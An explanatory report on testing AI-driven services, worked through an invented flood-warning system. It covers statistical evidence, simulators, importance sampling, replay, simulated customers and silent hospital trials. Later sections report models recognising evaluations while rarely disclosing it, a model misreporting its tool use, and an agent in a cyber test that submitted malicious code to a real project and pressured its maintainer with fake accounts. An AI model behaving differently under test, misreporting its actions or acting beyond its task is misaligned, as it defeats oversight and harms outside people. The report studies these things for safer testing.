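Suppose the language model names a wrong shelter in 0.2% of drafts. If drafts are independent, the model has a 13.5% chance of producing 1,000 without this error. If the supplier runs that test five times, the chance of at least one error-free run is 52%. The five runs would contain about ten bad drafts on average, but a supplier who reported only an error-free run would disclose none of them.

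The simplest remedy is to record every attempt and count all the results together. Planners who want to allow a second attempt can instead require more clean tests in each attempt, so that the total chance of passing a bad system stays at 5%. For a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, each attempt would need about 36,900 clean tests instead of 29,956.

Zhao and colleagues consider a company that blames a fatal crash on bad luck and asks to continue testing. They calculate how many more clean miles would restore the confidence it had before the crash, while still counting the death. For a company with an extremely long clean record, this number approaches 1/ε, or about 9 billion miles in their example.

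### Results from an earlier version

A company that finds a fault usually fixes it, but the earlier test results then describe the old version, and the repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix could make a program worse by any amount. They see no way to become confident in a fix other than running the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

An improving trend doesn't solve this. The 2019 road-test paper fitted trend models to 51 months of Waymo's reports of disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software. The models were useful for planning tests but couldn't detect that the latest update had made the car worse until the car failed again.

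Old results still have some value if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues start with a version that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence given the 90% prior. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, all the old miles count and no new ones are needed. If the assessor is only 99% confident of that, the new version needs about 19 million new miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

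The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the old version started with a 90% prior that it had met the engineers' target, while the only prior for the new one is an 80% belief that it is no worse. Without new tests, the conservative method can never give more confidence in the new version than the assessor has that it is no worse than the old one. If the flood service's supplier updated the language model and the region was 80% sure that the update was harmless, no number of old drafts could support a claim about the updated service at 95% confidence.

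## Searching for failures in a simulated environment

The 60 flooded district-days in the invented service's records probably don't include the worst combinations of rain, broken gauges and tired forecasters. Testers can create those combinations in a simulator thousands of times without endangering anyone. The results are useful only if the simulated river behaves enough like the real one.

### The parts of a simulator

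Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a simulated test in terms of a system, an environment, disturbances and a safety rule. For the invented flood service, these might be:

- The system under test is the forecasting model, the language model and the software that connects them.
- The environment model turns rain into river levels and gauge readings. It also includes simulated forecasters.
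- The disturbances are whatever the testers vary from run to run, such as the rainfall in each quarter of an hour, the gauges that drop out, and the minutes each forecaster spends on a draft.
- The failure rule counts a run as a failure if any flooded district gets its alert less than three hours before the water arrives.

The failure rule has to be exact because a program applies it to every run, and a program could not apply a rule against aircraft flying "dangerously close". Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

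For some purposes, testers also need to know how likely each disturbance is. They can estimate this from records or ask experts.

### From software alone to real hardware

Testers can replace parts of the simulation with real equipment. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of self-driving systems and describes the usual levels of replacement. The right-hand column gives rough equivalents for the invented flood service.

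| Level | What it means for a car | Flood service |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | The driving logic and the surroundings are both computer models | The forecasting model alone runs on simulated rivers |
| Software in the loop | The car's actual software drives in a simulated world | All the service's software runs on simulated readings |
| Hardware in the loop | Real hardware, such as the control computer, receives simulated inputs | A real gauge and radio receive simulated signals |
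| Vehicle in the loop | A real car moves while some or all of its surroundings are virtual | Real forecasters check drafts during a simulated storm |

In another variant, mixed reality, testers add virtual objects to what the real sensors pick up. According to the review, these labels don't specify which components are real, so a test record should list each real component.

At every level, the simulation should respond to what the system does, which a fixed recording can't do. For example, if a car brakes late, it ends up closer to the car ahead, and its next camera image changes.

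### Three different tasks

Testers can use a simulator to find any failure at all, to find the most likely failure, or to estimate the probability of failure.

Finding any failure, which engineers call falsification, helps with debugging. It doesn't require probabilities, so the failure it finds may be very unlikely. The flood service would surely fail if a year's rain fell in an hour, but knowing that would be of little use to the region.

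Finding the most likely failure shows engineers what to fix first. In the flood service, it might be an ordinary winter storm that arrives while one forecaster is on a break. But even the most likely failure may be very improbable, and thousands of other sequences of events may also cause failures. An approver therefore can't infer how often the service will fail from the probability of this one failure.

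That requires an estimate of the total probability of failure, which depends on how often each disturbance occurs in real life. Counting the failures found by a search that seeks out bad cases can't provide this estimate. If half the storms tried in such a search caused late alerts, that wouldn't mean half of real storms will.

### Optimisation and reinforcement learning

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. If a six-hour storm is divided into quarter-hours, and each can have just ten possible amounts of rain, there are 10²⁴ different storms.

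Optimisation speeds up the search by scoring how close each run came to failure. The score might be the smallest distance between two aircraft or, for the flood service, the time to spare before the three-hour limit. Suppose one simulated storm leaves 50 minutes to spare and a slower-moving one leaves 20. The program tries variations of the slower storm, including one in which longer checks by the forecasters reduce the margin to 5 minutes, and continues until an alert goes out late. To look for the most likely failure, the score also favours probable storms.

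The search can get stuck on a storm that every small change makes less dangerous, even though a very different storm would cause a failure. Simulated annealing reduces this risk by sometimes accepting a less dangerous storm and continuing from there. When each run takes a lot of computation, Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to predict which storm is most worth trying next.

These methods usually choose a whole storm at once. A reinforcement learning program instead chooses each disturbance after seeing the simulation's current state, and learns from rewards which choices lead to failure. One version, adaptive stress testing, rewards each step with the logarithm of the disturbance's probability and imposes a penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely sequence that ends in failure earns the highest total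 reward.

Testers can run such a search without seeing the simulator's inner workings. A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes researchers who found failures in an aircraft collision-avoidance system while controlling only the simulator's random seed, the number that determines its random events. This could help outside testers when a supplier treats the design as a trade secret. However, reinforcement learning often needs many runs, and its training can be unreliable.

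Guiding a search can help it find more failures. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested a small robot that steers around a track by camera. They added patches of noise to its images, concentrating on the areas that most affected its steering. In a typical search, 70% of the noise patterns drove the simulated robot off the track, compared with 54% for an unguided search. Both searches tried 1,000 variations, but the guided one took about 58% longer, so its advantage for a given amount of computing time is less clear.

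### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the real probability of failure from runs that overrepresent dangerous cases, by giving each result a weight that cancels the exaggeration:

P̂ = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)] × F(xᵢ)

Here P̂ is the estimated probability of failure and N is the number of runs. For the disturbances xᵢ in run i, p is their probability in real life and q is their probability in the test. F is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't.

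Suppose a certain type of storm occurs in the invented region on 1 day in 1,000. The flood service sends a late alert on 10% of those days, and the testers assume it never does on other days. The true probability P of failure on a random day is then 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

If the testers simulate days at their natural frequency, the standard error of their estimate, as a fraction of P, is

√[(1 − P) ÷ (N × P)]

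For a relative standard error of 10%, N must be 0.9999 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.1²), or about a million runs, nearly all of which would simulate uneventful days.

Now suppose the testers simulate only storm days. Storms are then 1,000 times as common in the test as in reality, so each failure gets a weight of 1/1,000. The failure rate among these runs is 10%, and the same formula gives N = 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1²), or 900 runs. About 90 of the runs would fail, and the estimate would be (90 ÷ 900) × (1 ÷ 1,000), or 1 in 10,000. The testers get the same precision with about one-thousandth as many runs.

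### How the estimate can go wrong

Simulating only storm days takes fewer runs, but it assumes that the service never fails on other days. Suppose snowmelt sometimes floods a steep valley in dry weather. One gauge jumps while its neighbours stay level and no rain falls, so the software quarantines the gauge as faulty and the alert goes out late. If this happens on 1 in 5,000 of the other days, the true probability of failure is about 3 in 10,000. The testers would still estimate 1 in 10,000, because they never simulate a dry day. More storm runs would make the estimate look more precise without correcting this error.

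The formula is therefore valid only if the test can produce every kind of failure that occurs in the real world. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, point out that programs that choose q automatically can also miss failures. When failures fall into separate groups, these programs can miss the less likely groups, which biases the estimate. A common warning sign is a few runs with very large weights, but it wouldn't appear in the flood example, where every weight is 1/1,000.

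Adding some ordinary days to the test is sensible but requires many runs. In 900 simulated dry days, the testers would have only about a 16% chance of seeing even one snowmelt failure. To show with 95% confidence that other days add less than 1 in 100,000 to the estimate, they would need about 300,000 such runs without a failure. Falsification takes fewer runs to challenge the assumption, because a single late alert on a dry day would disprove it. However, a search that finds no late alerts doesn't prove the assumption is true.

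The weight can also be wrong. Twenty years of records would contain only about seven of these storm days, which is consistent with a true frequency from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 500. The probability of failure could then be from about 0.4 to 2 in 10,000, a much wider range than the 10% standard error implies.

When a simulation runs fast enough, testers can check the method against ordinary sampling. Kruse and colleagues set aside 10 million ordinary runs of a simulated F-16's ground-collision avoidance system for this comparison. It reveals sampling mistakes but not simulator errors, because those affect both methods equally.

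### Testing the simulator's fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a test environment reproduces the features of live operation that affect the result. How much fidelity a test needs depends on its purpose. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), practitioners said that a simulator may be adequate for testing how a car plans its movements but not for testing its sensors.

The most direct check is to compare matched cases. The flood service's testers could feed the recorded rain from a past storm into the simulator and compare the simulated river with the real one. They should use storms that nobody used to tune the simulator, and compare the pass-or-fail verdicts as well as the water levels. Suppose the real river floods 30 minutes earlier than the simulated one. An alert that gives 3 hours 10 minutes' notice in the simulator would give only 2 hours 40 minutes in reality, which would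 turn a pass into a failure. The same error wouldn't change the verdict for an alert with five hours' notice.

Testers should also check the simulated sensors separately. *SCORE* (Kim and Kim, 2026) did this for a simulator of drones flying through fog in caves. The simulated depth readings matched the shape of the scene to within about three centimetres, and the fog weakened signals almost exactly as a standard physical law predicts. Kim and Kim calculated the true distance to each obstacle directly from the scene's geometry, so errors in the simulated sensors could not affect these reference values. The simulated fog also agreed with real bad-weather data, but this is weaker evidence because they had tuned the simulator to those data.

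Movement and timing need separate checks. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) sent identical commands to a small car and its simulated copy. The simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one, and the radius of its left turns was 45% smaller. They also timed 5,000 cycles to confirm that delays in the test equipment did not distort the car's behaviour.

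Some parameters remain uncertain even after such checks. If nobody knows how wet the invented region's soil is before a storm, testers can run the same storm with the driest and the wettest plausible soil. If the service passes with one and fails with the other, the verdict is unresolved until someone measures the soil. Repeating the run with one assumed value reduces random error but not any error in that value.

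Real trials can sometimes correct simulated results. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a method that estimates a simulator's bias from a few paired real and simulated trials, then uses that estimate to adjust the results of a much larger set of simulated trials. The correction depends on the quality of those few pairs and may not apply to conditions they leave out.

A system trained in a simulator may have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns. A test in the same simulator would then reward that behaviour. Testing in a different simulator would help, though that simulator could have some of the same errors.

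### Whether simulated failures recur in reality

Researchers seldom measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to a real robot, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). Driving research has a similar gap, with only 8 of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues using a pass/fail or disengagement rate as a measure.

Sohail and colleagues did check their results on a real robot. From 600 noise patterns, they chose 30 that had driven the simulated robot off the track and 30 that had not. They ran each pattern twice in simulation and once on the real robot, and compared each simulated run with the real one:

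| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on | 28 | 31 |

When the simulated robot failed, the real one also failed 95% of the time (58 of 61). But only 67% of the real failures (58 of 86) also occurred in simulation. When the simulated robot stayed on the track, the real one still left it 47% of the time (28 of 59), so in this experiment a simulated pass was poor evidence of safety.

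The study's 120 comparisons rest on only 60 real runs, and one run per pattern isn't enough to distinguish a consistent failure from bad luck. The real track also had tighter turns than the simulated one, which could explain some of the missed failures. The researchers chose half the patterns because those patterns had failed in simulation, so the percentages don't apply to the robot's ordinary driving.

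The 2025 experiment with the small car used matching tracks and obstacles in its real and simulated runs, yet the simulator both missed real failures and produced false ones. In the harder of two layouts, one driving system failed in 4 of 8 real runs but in none of 8 software-only runs. Another passed all 5 real runs and failed all 5 simulated ones. Putting the real car in a fully virtual world helped little: the first system failed in 2 of 8 runs and the second in all 5. When the researchers instead added virtual objects to real sensor data, the failure counts for both systems matched those in the real runs.

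The first system failed because of errors in detecting obstacles. When it received the obstacles' exact positions instead, it passed all 8 runs both in simulation and in reality. The simulated sensors had been too clean to trigger these errors. The experiment used few runs and a scale-model car, but it shows how replacing one component at a time can locate a simulator's error.

*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports that all eight participants in an industrial trial rated a search tool effective at finding unknown failures, though one said they would still retest the robot in the real world.

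### Scenario coverage

Testers also need to know how much of the range of possible situations their runs have included. *WM-Cov* (2026) divides each feature of a driving scenario into categories, or bins, and calculates

coverage = bins that the tests have filled ÷ all allowed bins

It does the same for pairs of bins, because failures often come from a combination of circumstances.

Suppose the flood service's testers use four levels of rain, three starting river levels, three numbers of broken gauges and two staffing levels, making 12 bins. Four well-chosen runs could fill all 12, for 100% coverage. But there are 53 possible pairs of bins from different features, and four runs can include at most 24 of them, or 45%. Testing every combination of all four features would take 4 × 3 × 3 × 2, or 72 runs.

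Even those 72 runs would leave large gaps. If one combination makes the service fail one time in ten, its single run would probably pass. Coverage also leaves out anything the testers didn't think to list. If snowmelt isn't a feature, coverage can reach 100% without a single test of it. It doesn't give a probability of failure either, because it counts common and rare situations equally.

Testing only the hardest situations isn't enough either. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that success in the hardest situations doesn't guarantee success in easier ones. The invented service might handle a storm across all 40 districts, when extra staff are on duty and every gauge is rising together, but miss a flood in one valley on a dry night.

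Corso and colleagues describe a practical rule for ending the search when additional tests barely increase coverage. But coverage can also level off because the search keeps returning to the same kinds of storm. Before stopping, testers could restart the search from very different conditions and see whether it finds new kinds of storm.

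## Replaying real traffic, simulating users and running silently

A simulator contains only the situations its builders thought to include. To find others before launch, testers can turn to real operation. They can run the system on recorded inputs, which engineers call replay, or run it silently, on live inputs while nobody acts on its outputs. If the system converses with people, they can also have a language model play the users. For the invented flood service, the three methods might look like this:

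| Method | What the testers do | What it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Run a new version on last winter's gauge readings | Forecasts and drafts that differ from the old version's | Live data links, and how people would have reacted to the new drafts |
| Simulated users | Have a language model play residents with questions about an alert | Mistakes that appear only after several messages | Whether real residents would ask the same things, or act on the answers |
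| Silent running | Run the whole service through a winter and hide its outputs from the forecasters | Late or missing data, slow software and the number of alerts | Whether forecasters would trust the drafts and residents would leave |

None of these methods shows how people would react to the system's outputs, which matters more for some parts of a system than others. A river doesn't respond to a forecast, so last winter's readings can fairly test a new forecasting model. Residents, however, may leave when they get an alert. If the old version sent an alert and half the district left, the fire service would have recorded few rescues, and its records couldn't show what would have happened if a new version had sent no alert. In a recorded conversation, the problem starts with the user's first message after the old system's reply, because the user is answering that reply.

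### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new language model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
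3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix the instructions for a grader, which is another language model, and use it to count each kind of misbehaviour. They freeze the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the actual rates with the forecasts.

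The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about tool use. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the results may not apply to these cases.

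The main comparison was with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test made from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. This test covers only nine categories of forbidden content. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of forbidden content in a category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

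That difference rests on few cases. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors were on extremist content, where the prompts produced no failures from any version and so could not show the direction of change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times. The simulation therefore did better only on large changes, though these matter most for a decision about release.

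OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports that the simulation's estimates of the rates themselves were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7.

### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest forecast is that a new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate than this "no change" forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score over all 20 was no better. Many rates had barely changed, so the "no change" forecast was already close for those categories. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in 8 of these, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

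The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the simulation had predicted a steep fall in a behaviour that became about three times as common. The "no change" forecast would have been much closer.

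Calculator hacking is also the audit's only known success. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit detected it when the researchers later ran the test on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. They knew of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations from this period, so they could not test whether the audit would detect a rarer one.

The researchers registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release they made the simulator more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they looked at the outcomes. The results above come from the April forecasts. The outcomes could not have influenced those forecasts, but the forecasts came too late to inform the release decision. The March forecasts estimated GPT-5.4's rates better than the challenging prompts did, but the difference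 could easily have been due to chance.

### Separating environment error from input error

A replay can give a wrong forecast because people use the new model differently from the old one, which is an input error. It can also go wrong because the test software runs the model differently from the live service, which is an environment error. To separate them, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then ran it in the simulator on its own live conversations. This gave them three rates to compare:

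| Rate | Source of the conversations | Where GPT-5.4 ran |
|---|---|---|
| A | Users of GPT-5.2 | Simulator |
| B | Users of GPT-5.4 | Simulator |
| C | Users of GPT-5.4 | Live service |

The difference between A and B is the input error, because only the conversations changed. The difference between B and C is the environment error, because only the software changed. These errors can partly cancel, so the forecast may be accurate even if the simulator has a fault.

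Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the test software and the live software, which OpenAI has since corrected.

Before releasing a new model, testers can check the replay for environment error by running the current model in it. In the invented flood service, they could run the current model on last winter's recorded readings and compare its forecasts with the ones it issued at the time. If the forecasts differed, the replay would be at fault, and the testers would need to fix it before using it to judge a new model.

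Replay is harder when a model uses tools, because the web pages and files it relied on may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses for 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. However, the simulator and the judge were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they might have missed the same errors.

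Replay also misses rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The invented flood service could measure only much more common failures, because a replay of all 20 years with an alert threshold of 2% would produce just 270 alerts. If the language model drafted each alert once and never named a wrong shelter, testers could conclude from the rule of three only that the error rate is below about 1.1%. They would still need adversarial tests, which try to provoke bad outputs.

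Outside auditors seldom have access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried forecasting from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An auditor could use such a forecast to see roughly which problems are common, but not to check whether a system meets a strict limit.

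### Simulated customers at Nubank

Replay stops after one reply, so testers who want to see a whole conversation need someone to continue it. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) used simulated customers to test support agents at Nubank, a bank with many customers in Brazil. A program called Snowglobe gives each simulated customer a problem and a writing style. The customer responds to whatever the agent says, and Snowglobe invents the data that the agent would normally get from the bank's computers.

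The researchers checked the simulator using four versions of an agent that handled card deliveries. Real customers had already used all four. For each version, the researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones. A language model graded every conversation on five points, such as whether the agent had mishandled a request for a new card.

The simulation correctly identified the best and the worst of the four versions but swapped the two in the middle. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But with only four versions, there are just 24 possible rankings, and four of those are either correct or have just one neighbouring pair swapped, so a random ranking would do at least this well 17% of the time. The simulator's design clearly made a difference, though. When the researchers simply prompted a language model to play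 the customers, the simulation ranked the best version last.

The simulated customers didn't write like real ones. They typed a median of 111 words per conversation, while real customers typed 19. Seven of the bank's experts read 100 conversations without knowing which were real, and correctly identified 35 of the 50 simulated conversations and 42 of the 50 real ones. Longer messages probably make the agent's job easier because they contain more of the details it needs. The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' medical study had a similar advantage.

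If the invented flood service answered residents' questions, a simulated resident might write, "I live on the ground floor at 14 Mill Lane with my mother, who uses a wheelchair. Where should we go?" A real resident might write "do we have to leave". Testers should include many messages like the second and check whether the service asks where the person is and who is with them.

Nubank then took two of the agents it had screened and tested them on real customers, comparing each with the agent it would replace. The first handled a wider range of card requests than the old agent. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher, and the satisfaction score (the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not) was 36.7 points higher. For the second, the bank later replaced this agent's language model with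 Qwen3.5, which anyone can download. The share who finished without asking for a person rose by another 8.8 points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

Before any customer used Qwen3.5, it failed a check on looking up information in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model it would replace. The engineers rewrote its instructions to reduce these failures.

The chosen agents did well in the live trials, but the trials don't show how much the simulations contributed. Part of the first gain may have come from the new agent's wider range. The study also reports no live trial of a version the simulations rejected, so the simulations may have ruled out some good versions.

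The study did not test the bank's back-end systems, because Snowglobe simulated their responses. A simulated agent could report that a new card was on its way even if the real ordering system would have rejected the request or taken a minute to answer. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Two of the study's 16 authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, and the rest work for Nubank, so having an outside group repeat the comparison with more versions would be useful.

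### Silent trials in hospitals

Silent running tests the back-end systems because the whole service operates in its real setting. Hospitals use it to try out a model before clinicians see its predictions. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

An older trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto shows that running a model silently can reveal failures that tests on past records miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that will need surgery. On held-back images from the hospital's records, its AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran it on images of 523 kidneys from new patients without showing clinicians the predictions. The AUROC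 was 0.50, no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, the model classed every kidney as obstructed, though only 136 were.

The new patients were younger than those in the training data, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, which lose some detail, while the new ones were lossless PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85. Because the researchers had used these images to find the repair, they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 other kidneys, where its AUROC was 0.91. A test on the old images could not have exposed this fault, since those were all JPEGs.

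Faults can also occur before and after the model runs. According to Campanella and colleagues, a system might fail to identify an eligible patient, fail to fetch an image, or return its result too late to be useful. A silent trial can measure how often each of these happens. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* adds the number of alerts to these measurements, which a hospital can use to estimate how much extra work to expect.

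Testers should freeze the model and its threshold before the silent run starts. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) set thresholds on old cases and left them unchanged throughout the run.

### How much a silent year would show

In one year, the invented flood service would receive about 4.2 million gauge readings, more than enough to measure how often data arrive late or not at all. At a threshold of 2%, it would draft about 14 alerts. But there would be only about three flooded district-days, too few to measure the service's sensitivity. If floods come in storms that each flood five districts, there would be 0.6 such storms a year on average, and the chance of a year with no floods would be e^(−0.6), or about 55%.

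A hospital can collect cases for a silent test quickly. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, a model that predicts length of stay for children with heart conditions ran silently on 1,052 admissions in six months, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*.

The outcomes can be misleading even with plenty of cases, because the existing service keeps working during a silent run. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless. Over the following year, officials handed out rental assistance as usual, including to 12 people on the list, and 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. If the assistance kept some of the 12 in their homes, the model was right about their risk, but its predictions were counted as errors.

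Silent running also raises an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that it can withhold information that clinicians might have acted on, which complicates patients' consent. In the flood service, the hidden model might give a district a 90% chance of flooding when the old method had issued no warning. It would be wrong to let people drown to protect the trial's results. The planners could appoint someone outside the warning office to watch the hidden forecasts, with permission to alert the forecasters when the predicted chance of flooding exceeds an agreed level. The planners would then report those cases separately, because the forecasters had seen the prediction.

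A silent run cannot show how people respond to the outputs. *TRIAGE* explains that only a study in which clinicians see the predictions can show whether they make better decisions, tire of alerts, or rely too much on the model. Testing this for the flood service would require rehearsals with real forecasters and residents, followed by a limited live release.

Hospitals have no agreed rules for silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that the review of silent evaluations found inconsistent terms and no formal guidance. An international project is now writing guidance, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. For now, a buyer told that a product has passed a silent trial should ask how many cases it included, whether the developers changed the model during it, and whether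 staff could see the outputs.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if its inputs look like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Replay removes most of these clues because real users wrote the messages.

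The model's written reasoning showed a similar pattern. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. But the real and replayed rates are averages over mostly ordinary conversations, so they don't rule out that a model becomes suspicious in the few conversations where misbehaviour would do most harm.

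The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models before their release. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that these tests show that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The monitor is often another AI model that reads a system's actions and written reasoning.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so testers can't assume a model is unaware of a test just because its reasoning never mentions one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* quotes earlier AISI results showing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For the model before it, the figures were 72% and 11%.

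The invented flood service's forecasting model receives only numbers and has no awareness of being tested. Its language model might recognise a test if the draft concerned "Test District 1" and a river called "Example". Testers could avoid this by replaying real forecasts with real place names. But residents could then mistake a test draft for a real one, so nothing in the test should be able to reach them.

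### Isolating the test environment

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, AISI tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, and deliberately gave the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside its task that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

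Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

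AISI's incident was one of several that year in which agents acted during tests in ways their operators had not intended. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring runs live, and reconsidered the tests' design. AISI concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. For the flood service, this means the computer running a replay or rehearsal should have no password for the public alert system and no network connection to it.

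## Testing what the system tells the public

Some AI systems send text straight to the public. The hypothetical flood service sends alerts, while other systems give advice, explain decisions, or answer questions about who qualifies for a benefit. Readers usually can't see the data behind the text, so they are unlikely to notice an error.

Even a correct message can go out by mistake, to the wrong people or too late. On 29 November 2026, the US National Weather Service issued a tsunami warning for part of Alaska after an earthquake off the Aleutian Islands. According to OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026), staff at Washington state's emergency agency saw the warning and set off sirens along Washington's coast, which the warning did not cover. A city councillor heard reports of gridlock and minor collisions as residents fled to high ground. AI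 played no part in this mistake, and checking the warning's wording would not have prevented it.

### Facts and required fields

Testers first compare each statement in a draft with the source record, meaning the data and approved documents the draft is based on. For the invented service, the record would include the district, the chance of flooding, the expected time and the list of open shelters. Software can compare names, numbers and times exactly, but a person or another model has to judge looser statements, such as "the river is rising quickly".

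A message can also mislead without stating anything false. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) replayed 69 cases in which an official US weather alert was active. When the assistant under test could not see the alert, 26 of its 69 responses (38%) implied that there was no threat, mostly by describing calm conditions. None explicitly denied that an alert existed, so a test that looked only for such denials would have missed the problem. Instructing the assistant to admit that it could not see alerts didn't help, since 31 responses were then falsely reassuring.

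Giving the assistant the alerts stopped the false reassurance but did not prevent false alarms. With the alert feed and a neutral prompt, the assistant raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 cases that had no alert, but it raised none with the prompt its developer normally used. Testers therefore need to include cases in which the right message is that nothing is happening.

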